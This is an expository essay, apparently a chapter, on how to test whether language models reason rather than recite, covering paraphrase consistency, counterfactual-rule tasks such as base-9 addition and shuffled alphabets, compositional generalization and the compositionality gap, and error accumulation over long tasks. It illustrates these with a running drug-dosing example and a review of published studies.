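A paraphrase that changes the meaning makes a good model look inconsistent. "What dose does this patient need?" and "What dose do doctors usually give this patient?" have different answers if doctors often get the dose wrong. If a share d of the pairs get conflicting answers, at least d/2 of all the answers must be wrong, but if up to a share b of the pairs are faulty in this way, that minimum falls to (d − b)/2.

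Elazar and colleagues had language researchers check a sample of their paraphrases, and the researchers accepted 95.5%. If the other 4.5% were all faulty, and faulty pairs were equally common in the full test, the proven error rate for BERT-large would fall only from about 19% to 17%. But if a model gave inconsistent answers on only 4% of pairs, the same rate of faulty pairs could account for every inconsistency.

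A tendency to say yes makes a model look more consistent on paraphrase tests. A model that agrees with whatever the tester proposes will say yes to "Is 200 mg right for a patient at 50?" however the question is worded. If the tester also asks whether 200 mg is wrong, the model will say yes again and contradict itself. A good test therefore includes pairs of questions whose correct answers differ as well as pairs whose correct answers match.

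The direction of the changes can reveal a milder bias. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. They reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily and checked by hand that its meaning hadn't changed. Half of the "no violation" verdicts flipped, but only 7% of the "violation" verdicts did. A single disagreement rate would have hidden this lean toward finding violations.

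### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers who want consistency might train for it directly. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT to give matching answers to paraphrases of three relations, while continuing to train it to predict missing words. On 25 other relations, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and its accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%.

Without the ordinary training, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, below the 24.4% that always giving the most common answer would have scored. The reward for agreement doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so the model could get it by becoming less sensitive to the question.

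Improving consistency on one check may not improve it on others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make related ones more consistent. This improved consistency on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve it on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

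Porada did find that enforcing consistency helped. One version of the plausibility model scored an event at every level of generality and kept the highest score, so "a dentist breathes" could never score lower than "a person breathes". The chance that it ranked a plausible event above an implausible one rose from 0.64 to 0.67 on one set of human ratings and from 0.67 to 0.74 on another. Giving the model only the list of categories brought no such gain. The rule probably helped because it is usually true of the events in the test, whereas the forecasting adjustment could only reconcile the model's own guesses. The rule is wrong for some events, since it would make "a man gives birth" as plausible as "a person gives birth".

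Anyone testing a model should therefore find out which consistency checks its developers used in training and include others in the test. If the developers trained the model on paraphrases of dosing questions, a better test would use converse questions and some doses that a pharmacist has checked against the label.

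## Changing the rules of a familiar task

A tester can also change a rule the model learned in training and see whether it can apply the new one. Suppose the drug's maker releases a weaker version that needs 3 mg for each mL/min of clearance. The tester states the new rule in the prompt and asks for the dose at a clearance of 50. A model that applies the new rule answers 150 mg, while one that still uses the old rule answers 100 mg.

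To make what researchers call a counterfactual task, a tester takes a familiar task that the model does well and replaces its usual rule with a different one, stated in the prompt. The new version should need the same kind of reasoning and be, as far as possible, equally hard. The tester gives the model a comprehension check, an easy question that it can answer only if it has taken in the new rule, and then compares its scores on the two versions. A model with a general procedure should do about equally well on both, but one whose procedure works only for the usual rule should do worse on the new version.

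### Eleven tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 on them. Their best-known task is adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, we start with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and three left over. We write 3 and carry 1, and the left column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The answer is 63, but in base 10 it would be 62.

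GPT-4 solved all 1,000 base-10 problems but only 23.4% of the base-9 ones. When prompted to think step by step, it solved 98.2% in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. The comprehension check asked which number comes next (in base 9, for example, 30 comes right after 28), and GPT-4 passed it 90% of the time. Even if every failed check meant that GPT-4 hadn't grasped base 9, that would account for only about 10 points of the 60-point drop between bases with step-by-step prompting.

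The table gives GPT-4's results on all the tasks. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in every task except writing programs.

| Task | What changed | Usual rule | New rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9, not base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90% |
| Working out what a program does | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 91% |
| Writing a program | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 82.5% | 40.5% | 78% |
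| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76% | 66–70% | 95–100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97% |
| Locating objects from compass directions | Directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98% | 9–71% | 100% |
| Drawing an object with code | Upside down or rotated | 86% | 47–52% | 87–99% |
| Fingering guitar chords | One or two strings retuned | 42.5% | 10–26% | 100% |
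| Naming a note in a famous tune | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | A different rule for the number on the cards | 100% | 61% | 96% |

GPT-4 did worse under the new rule on every task, but most of its scores were still far above chance. A guess at a two-digit sum would be right about 1% of the time, so even GPT-4's 23.4% in base 9 is evidence that it had some procedure that carried over. Chess is an exception, because coin tosses would get about half of the 400 openings right and would match or beat GPT-4's 53.6% nearly one time in ten.

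Wu and colleagues also found that when a model did better on a task under the usual rule, it generally did better under the new one too. They conclude that a model may do some reasoning and some reciting. They acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the altered tasks in training, since base-9 sums and rotated drawings exist online. If so, the scores under the new rules overstate how well the models' skills transfer to unfamiliar rules.

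### More steps or an old habit

A drop in performance might only mean that the new version is harder. Most people who add easily in base 10 would be slower in base 9 and make more mistakes. Wu and colleagues give the example of a musician who has to name a note from a tune in an unusual key. She may first recall the note in the usual key and then shift it. A model might similarly convert base-9 numbers to base 10, add them, and convert the answer back.

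A rough calculation shows that extra steps can explain the drop only if GPT-4 was also much less reliable at each step. If adding in base 10 takes two steps, one for each column, and GPT-4 gets each step right 99.1% of the time, it would get 0.991², or 98.2%, of the sums right, which matches its actual score. If base 9 took eight equally reliable steps, it would get 0.991⁸, or about 93%, right. To score only 38.6%, as it did, GPT-4 would have to get each of the eight steps wrong about 11% of the time, rather than 0.9%.

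Comparing the new rules with one another gives better evidence. Base 8 takes as many steps as base 9, but without being told to work step by step, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. It also did better in base 16 than in base 11. Wu and colleagues suggest that bases 8 and 16 are more common in the training data. Similarly, when they altered the compass directions, GPT-4 did best with north and south swapped, perhaps because some programming libraries draw the vertical axis upside down. Difficulty alone doesn't explain these differences, so the models of 2023 probably relied partly on having seen the common cases.

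People, too, reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the correct inference, as Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. So a drop in accuracy when the rules of a familiar task change is not enough to show that a model reasons differently from a person.

Wu and colleagues didn't test people on their tasks, but they expect that people would do well given enough time, based on the linguists' distinction between competence and performance. The same distinction may apply to GPT-4. Its score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when its prompt included 16 worked examples. The examples may have helped it use a competence it already had, or they may have taught it the method. It scored 99.9% in base 10 with the same number of examples, so a gap remained.

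### Telling the old rule from a slip

A model can fail a counterfactual task because it keeps using the old rule or because it makes slips while following the new one. As with the pharmacist's slips, the pattern of errors often shows which of these happened.

Base 7 addition is better than base 9 addition for testing whether a model can follow a changed rule. If a model working in base 9 carries at ten instead of nine, the digit it writes is too low by one, which could also be a small slip. In base 7, the same mistake usually makes the digit too low by three. Take 26 + 35 in base 7. The right column adds up to eleven, which is one seven and four, so we write 4 and carry 1. The left column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 64. A model that adds in base 10 answers 61, and one that follows the new rule but forgets to carry answers 54.

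The tester should also leave out sums such as 21 + 34, which comes to 55 in both bases. About 24% of random two-digit sums in base 7 give the same digits in base 10, so a model that ignored the new rule would still score about 24%. The proportion is about the same in base 9, but Wu and colleagues' test probably contained few such sums, because Claude 1.3 got only 0.2% of the base-9 problems right. It got 99.8% right in base 10, and we would expect both scores from a model that always used the usual rule.

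Now suppose two models each answer 100 base-7 problems like 26 + 35 and get 60 right.

| Kind of answer | Example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64 | 60 | 60 |
| What base 10 would give | 61 | 36 | 3 |
| Right apart from a forgotten carry | 54 | 2 | 25 |
| Anything else | 44 | 2 | 12 |

Model A usually fails by going back to base 10, while Model B mostly follows the new rule but makes slips. The tester can check this by asking the 40 failed problems again. If Model B's slips are random, it should get about 24 of them (60%) right. If certain problems consistently lead Model A to use base 10, it will repeat most of its wrong answers. A base-7 calculator would help Model B, but it would help Model A only if Model A used it.

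Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, ran this kind of repeated test on eight reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The prompt explained how to carry in base 7, and each model had 32 attempts at each problem. One small model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, got only 8% of three-digit additions right on its first attempt, but 98% right at least once. An 8% chance of success on every attempt at every problem would give about 93%. So the model could solve nearly all the problems under the new rule, but very unreliably.

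The same model never got a base-7 multiplication right when the numbers had seven or more digits. All eight models solved every base-10 addition problem within 32 attempts, but they left an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems unsolved. That comparison changes both the operation and the base, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the unfamiliar base. The models also weren't the strongest available in 2026.

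Stronger models also make slips under the usual rule. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that frontier models became much less accurate at ordinary addition as the numbers got longer. Misaligning digits or carrying incorrectly accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying errors looked largely like independent random failures. A tester should therefore measure how often a model slips on base-10 problems of the same length before blaming its errors on the new base.

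Other failures do look like Model A's. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two small models' scores fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% when the questions gave rules that contradicted what the models had learned. In their written reasoning, the models went back to the familiar facts.

### Letters in a shuffled alphabet

The longest-running dispute about counterfactual tasks concerns letter puzzles. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem, and the researchers concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy.

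But GPT-3 had seen the alphabet many times in training, so in *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) shuffled the alphabet and moved some letters two places instead of one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved between 2 and 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols. They tested 263 people as well as three GPT models.

On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% correct across all the alphabets, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with each alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply on the altered alphabets. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles, where people averaged only 26% to 36%. The models generally passed a comprehension check that asked for the next or previous letter, so Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had understood the new alphabets but were less robust than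 people.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that GPT-4's difficulty was with counting. To see that a letter has moved two places, the solver has to find both letters in an unfamiliar list and count the distance between them. When Webb and his colleagues asked GPT-4 for the distance between two letters at most two places apart, it was right only 10.8% of the time, worse than picking a number at random from that range.

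Webb, Holyoak and Lu then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the shuffled-alphabet puzzles on its own, but with programs it did about as well as people. When they told this version not to run programs, it solved only 22.5%. Their 2024 preprint of the reply adds a test with a newly shuffled alphabet, on which GPT-4 with programs did about as well as before, so recall of published puzzles can't explain its success.

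This is a good way to support a claim about competence. Webb and colleagues identified the missing skill and showed that the score rose when they supplied it and fell again when they took it away. In the example they print, though, the program does slightly more than count. GPT-4 worked out the rule from the letters' positions, then wrote code that also moved the last letter and built the answer. The result also reflects what GPT-4 could do with the programs it ran, much as a researcher's understanding may depend on a simulator.

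In one group's check, the models could usually name the next letter, while in the other's, GPT-4 couldn't say how far apart two letters were. These results are compatible because a model can name the next letter by copying whatever follows the given letter in the list, without measuring a distance. A comprehension check should therefore test each skill that the full task requires.

Counting also doesn't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results, from grids of numbers in which the solver has to find a pattern and fill in a missing cell. GPT-4 got 81.0% right when the missing cell was always the last one, but 47.7% when it could be anywhere. People got 71.5% and 77.1%. The grids had no shuffled list to count along, and GPT-4 could identify the blank's position in all nine cases. The last cell may be easier for GPT-4 because that is where the text would naturally continue, and GPT-4 was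 trained to continue text.

Newer models do much better on the letter puzzles. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five of these models 1,200 puzzles each in a shuffled alphabet.

| Model | One-place gaps | Two-place gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
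| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in Webb and colleagues' study averaged 51.5% on the puzzles with two-place gaps, a score that four of the five models beat. Citing the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4 as a limit on language models is therefore out of date. However, Long and colleagues used only one shuffled alphabet, from a set of puzzles that had been public for some time, so it may have been in the models' training data.

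Some of the low scores may also result from how the answers were marked. In one type of puzzle, the solver has to correct a letter that is out of order. Qwen3.8-27B got 3% of these right with two-place gaps, and GLM-5.3 got 7%. But Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4's ten wrong answers to puzzles of this type all followed a different rule that also fitted the example.

A sorting puzzle shows how this can happen. In the alphabet that begins "x y l k w", the string "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w". The rule could be to sort the letters or to swap the second and fourth. The next string, "h r q a j", becomes "j r q a h" under the first rule and "h a q r j" under the second. Long and colleagues' marking accepts only the intended answer, so a solver who uses the other rule is marked wrong. People make this kind of "mistake" too, and it accounted for 39% of their errors in Lewis and Mitchell's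 data. A tester who wants to know whether a model can follow a rule should make sure that only one rule fits, or state the rule outright.

### Changing a cause instead of a convention

Base 9 is a convention for writing numbers, so writing twelve tablets as 13 doesn't change how many there are. Similarly, a model can apply a new dosing rule of 3 mg for each mL/min without knowing that the kidneys have anything to do with it. These tests therefore show whether a model can adapt a procedure, but not whether it knows what depends on what in the world, the knowledge that matters on Woodward's account of explanation.

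To test that, researchers ask what would follow from a change in a causal system. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) divides the task into recognising that the question has changed a premise and then inferring the consequences. A base-9 addition prompt supplies the rule for inferring them, but in a causal question the model may have to work out for itself what else would change.

*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes intervention questions, which are about what happens if someone acts now, from counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if the past had been different. Grimaldi (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, argues that being able to answer intervention questions isn't enough to answer counterfactual ones. One reason is that a counterfactual question may require the solver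 to use what actually happened to infer something hidden.

Suppose a patient's kidneys clear 50 mL/min and she takes 200 mg a day of the original drug. The recommended dose at that clearance is only 100 mg, but the level of the drug in her blood is exactly as intended. What would the level have been if her kidneys had cleared 100 mL/min?

At the intended level, dose ÷ clearance is 2, so her total clearance must be 200 ÷ 2 = 100 mL/min. Her kidneys account for only half of that, so something else, perhaps her liver, must account for the other 50 mL/min. With better kidneys, her total clearance would have been 100 + 50 = 150 mL/min. The ratio would then have been 200 ÷ 150 = 1.33, making the level two thirds of what her doctor intended. A model that didn't infer this other source of clearance would calculate 200 ÷ 100 = 2 and answer that the level would have stayed the same.

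*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses computer programs and mathematics problems to test whether models can make this extra inference. On the programs, reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect on intervention questions but, according to the paper's summary, scored less than half on counterfactual ones. Most models without reasoning scored below 10% on counterfactual questions about programs with a certain kind of loop, although they could score over 70% on the matching intervention questions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller now.

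Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested newer models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. These scores are not percentages of correct answers, since nobody knows the right answers. Half of the score is the share of causal links in an answer that its text clearly supports, and the other half comes from marking the answer against a list of points that a good explanation should cover.

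Another model, GPT-5.4, did all the marking, and it comes from the same developer as the top scorer. Wang and colleagues report no human scores, so we can't tell how well a knowledgeable person would do. We also can't conclude that models are worse at reasoning about causes than about conventions by comparing the score of 64.6 with GPT-5.4's 97.3% on the letter puzzles. To make that comparison, testers need causal questions with definite answers, like the one about the patient's liver, and should give the same questions to people.

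## Combining known parts in new ways

Suppose a second medicine doubles the share of the drug that passes from the gut into the blood, so a patient who takes both needs half the usual dose. A model has learned the dosing rule for patients who take the drug alone. It has also learned that a patient with a clearance of 100 mL/min who takes both needs 100 mg. It has had no example of a patient with a clearance of 50 mL/min who takes both.

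| Clearance | Drug alone | With the second medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mL/min | 200 mg | 100 mg |
| 50 mL/min | 100 mg | ? |

The average level in the blood is proportional to

share absorbed × dose ÷ clearance

This patient has twice the usual absorption and half the usual clearance, so she needs a quarter of 200 mg, or 50 mg. A model that had learned to "take off 100 mg" for the second medicine would recommend no drug. A model that could handle only one factor at a time would recommend 100 mg, twice what she needs. Both models would fill in the other three cells correctly. Getting the last cell right takes compositional generalization, the ability to correctly handle new combinations of parts learned separately.

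### Why combination counts as a mark of understanding

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a "generality constraint" on thought. Someone who can think that one thing has a property must also be able to think that other things have it, and that the first thing has other properties. For example, a nurse who can think that Ann's kidneys are failing and that Bob is tall can also think that Bob's kidneys are failing. If she couldn't, we would doubt that she had the idea of failing kidneys. Philosophers disagree about how strong the constraint should be. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for Evans's strong version and defends a weaker one.

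Evans's constraint is about which thoughts someone can have, whether or not those thoughts are true. A model that recommends no drug for the patient at 50 has combined the two factors, but in the wrong way. Tests of combination usually require the right answer, so they are stricter than Evans's constraint.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made a similar claim about people, which they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book, where a tourist could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also willing to bet that animals rarely do, so that an animal able to pick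 out a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to pick out one of a triangle larger than a square.

They explain this by proposing that thoughts have parts. If the thought that John loves Mary consists of separate representations of John, Mary and loving, then a mind that can form it has everything it needs to form the thought that Mary loves John.

*A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik, 2024) characterises understanding itself by how someone composes inputs into outputs, as judged by a verifier. It counts any process that turns inputs into an output as composing, including recall of a memorised answer, so a tester who wants evidence about new combinations still has to choose questions that contain them.

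### What the argument says about neural networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionists, who wanted to explain the mind as a neural network. Someone could build a network that represents John loving Mary but can't represent Mary loving John, so being a network doesn't explain why minds are systematic. A system that builds formulas out of symbols can represent both by default. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run such a system, much as brain cells might. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma, in which connectionists either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing the theory they hoped to replace.

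Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that the argument doesn't rule out systematic behavior in networks, though people often think it does. They imagine a language with just four sentences: a is related to a, a to b, b to a, and b to b. A list of the four would let a speaker use all of them, but it wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four and never only three. On this reading, a perfect score on a test of new combinations wouldn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they wanted to know what guarantees the score. A clinic needs that explanation less, though it would help predict answers to combinations nobody has tested.

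Paul Smolensky accepted the demand for an explanation and tried to meet it with a network that represents each part of a thought by multiplying a role, such as the one who loves, by whoever fills it. Swapping John and Mary between the roles gives the reverse thought, using the same roles and people. Other researchers built their own networks, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether those networks met the challenge.

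Others question how systematic people are. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports that people often use shortcuts in combination tasks, and that networks trained on such tasks predict people's mix of answers better than purely symbolic models do. It concludes that networks are still worse than people at combining known parts, but that the gap is smaller than ever. If people also fail on some combinations, a tester needs their scores to compare with the network's, as with the shuffled-alphabet puzzles.

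### New commands from familiar words

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test of whether a network can combine known parts in new ways. The network learns to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes two walking steps. In the best-known version, training includes "jump" only on its own, while other verbs appear in many combinations. The test then uses commands such as "jump twice". The networks of the time did almost perfectly on a random sample of new commands but got nearly all the new "jump" commands wrong. These were small networks trained only on SCAN, so the result is weak evidence about current language models. Kim and Linzen's COGS test (2020) applies the idea to English sentences. For instance, a noun that appears only as a subject in training appears as an object in the test.

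Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* in 2023 that they had trained a network for this skill. Each training question introduces an invented language through examples. Suppose "dax" means a red disc, "fep" a green one and "kiki" a blue one. If "dax blicket" means three red discs and "fep blicket" means three green ones, then "kiki blicket" should mean three blue ones. The meanings change from question to question, so the network has to work them out from the examples. In the tests, one colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, like "jump" in SCAN. People did the same task without special training, and Lake and Baroni argued that the network matched human systematicity.

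Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network further and disagree. Its training languages included rules such as "repeat five times", but no rule could produce more than eight discs, so "repeat nine times" never came up. Someone who can repeat a disc five times can normally repeat it nine times, but in these tests the network struggled with rules even slightly outside its training range. It was also unsystematic on many problems within that range, and sensitive to irrelevant details. The network had learned to combine new words, but only within a limited scope.

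### The compositionality gap

Language models are too broad for a test like SCAN, because nobody can easily keep a word out of their training data. Press and colleagues took another approach in 2022, asking GPT-3 two-part questions and each part separately. They named the resulting measure the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-part questions that a model gets wrong among those where it gets both parts right:

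gap = 1 − (questions with both parts and the whole right) ÷ (questions with both parts right)

For example, a tester might ask who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* (John Boyne), when John Boyne was born (1971), and when the author of the book was born. The first two questions are the parts, and the third combines them. If the model gets both parts right in 120 of 200 such sets, and the combined question right in 78 of those 120, the gap is the share of the 120 where it fails the combined question, or 1 − 78/120 = 35%. The other 80 sets are excluded because the model got at least one part wrong. A model that gets few of the parts right can therefore still have a small gap.

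*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on 18 tasks, including facts, arithmetic and translation. One small Llama 3 model missed between 20% and 100% of the combined questions, depending on the task. On four selected tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. Reasoning models had smaller gaps than comparable models without reasoning. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

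Even a model that combines facts perfectly may have a gap. Suppose it recalls each part correctly 90% of the time, and each recall succeeds or fails independently. It would then answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of combined questions correctly, a gap of 19%. At that rate, unreliable recall could account for all of o4-mini's 18% gap. A tester can check this by asking for each part several times, in different wordings, and calculating the gap that unreliable recall alone would produce.

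A model can also answer a combined question correctly without combining anything. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which a model might give only because its training text often mentions her and the country together. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

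### With and without written reasoning

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models to combine facts and answer immediately, without writing out any steps. In one two-step question, models had to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
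|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four steps. The results for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that also contained the numbers from 1 to 300, which are irrelevant to the problem but give the model more text to process before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

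Much of the difficulty seems to come from recalling each fact. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the tables and the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. The reversal curse also largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt.

Small models may fail even then. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads three people's birth years and who was born in the same year as each of them, then must give the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing among the three years would succeed a third of the time. Most models with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, did little better than guessing after training on a trillion word-pieces. The best reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when 500 word-pieces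 of background text were added to the prompt. A user could avoid the problem by first asking who shares the person's birth year, then asking for that year.

Whether a model can combine facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could combine two of these facts when they wrote out their reasoning, but not when they had to answer immediately. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a familiar one even when they answered immediately. A hospital that trains a model on its own new dosing rules should therefore have the model write out its reasoning, even if the model combines older facts well without doing so.

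### Long multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied problems that need many steps: long multiplication, logic puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking any two that are next to each other. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but did badly on larger ones, even when its training included all the written steps.

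They then classified the errors in the models' written work. To work out 7 × 49, we multiply 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then calculate 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. A model that says 7 × 9 = 73 has made a local error. If it then carries 7 and gets 28 + 7 = 35, it has made a propagation error, because it did the step correctly but on a wrong number. They call it a restoration error if the model carries 7 but still writes 34, because the value is right although the step is wrong.

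Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models could do single steps but couldn't plan and combine them. But a person who knows long multiplication and makes one early slip will also produce a series of propagation errors, so these errors are weak evidence that someone doesn't know the method.

Two other findings better support Dziri and colleagues' conclusion that the models mostly match pieces of familiar calculations. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of their correct answers had at least one error in the steps, so those answers can't have depended entirely on the written work. The models also got a problem right more often when its parts had appeared frequently in the training data, though people too are better at calculations they have practised.

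### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, makes errors independently, and never corrects them, it completes n steps correctly with probability p^n. At 99% reliability per step, it completes 100 steps correctly only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A model that has learned every rule a long problem requires can therefore still fail most of the time.

Setting p^n equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

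n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Completes 10 steps | Completes 100 steps | Length at which it succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Dziri and colleagues prove more general results of this kind and argue that they may reveal a basic limit of language models. They note, though, that the results apply to any reliable but imperfect way of carrying out the steps, which would include a careful person with a pencil. So we can't use the results to judge whether whoever is doing the sum understands it.

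Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to argue that small gains in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. They tested this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists words with a number for each, then names one word at a time, and the model keeps a running total of the numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per step to produce that drop.

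The error rate rose as the task went on. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, the models, including larger ones, made more mistakes on later steps. Models trained to reason at length before answering didn't have this problem. They could also do many more steps at once. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four without writing out its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. So errors aren't always independent, and p^n can overestimate the success rate of a model that repeats its mistakes or underestimate that of one that notices and corrects them.

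### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported that as puzzles grew, the accuracy of reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 declined and then collapsed to near zero. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving skills.

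Lawsen (2025) objects in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models may have hit a limit on answer length. The model Claude Opus wrote much of this reply. At about ten word-pieces per move, a limit of 64,000 leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. The limit can't explain a collapse at 8 disks, which need only about 2,550 word-pieces. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early, citing one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

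But a model that stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled at about 8 disks. So the length of the answer was probably not the main cause of the failures.

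Lawsen's second objection was clearly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues originally counted the models as failing it. They later limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

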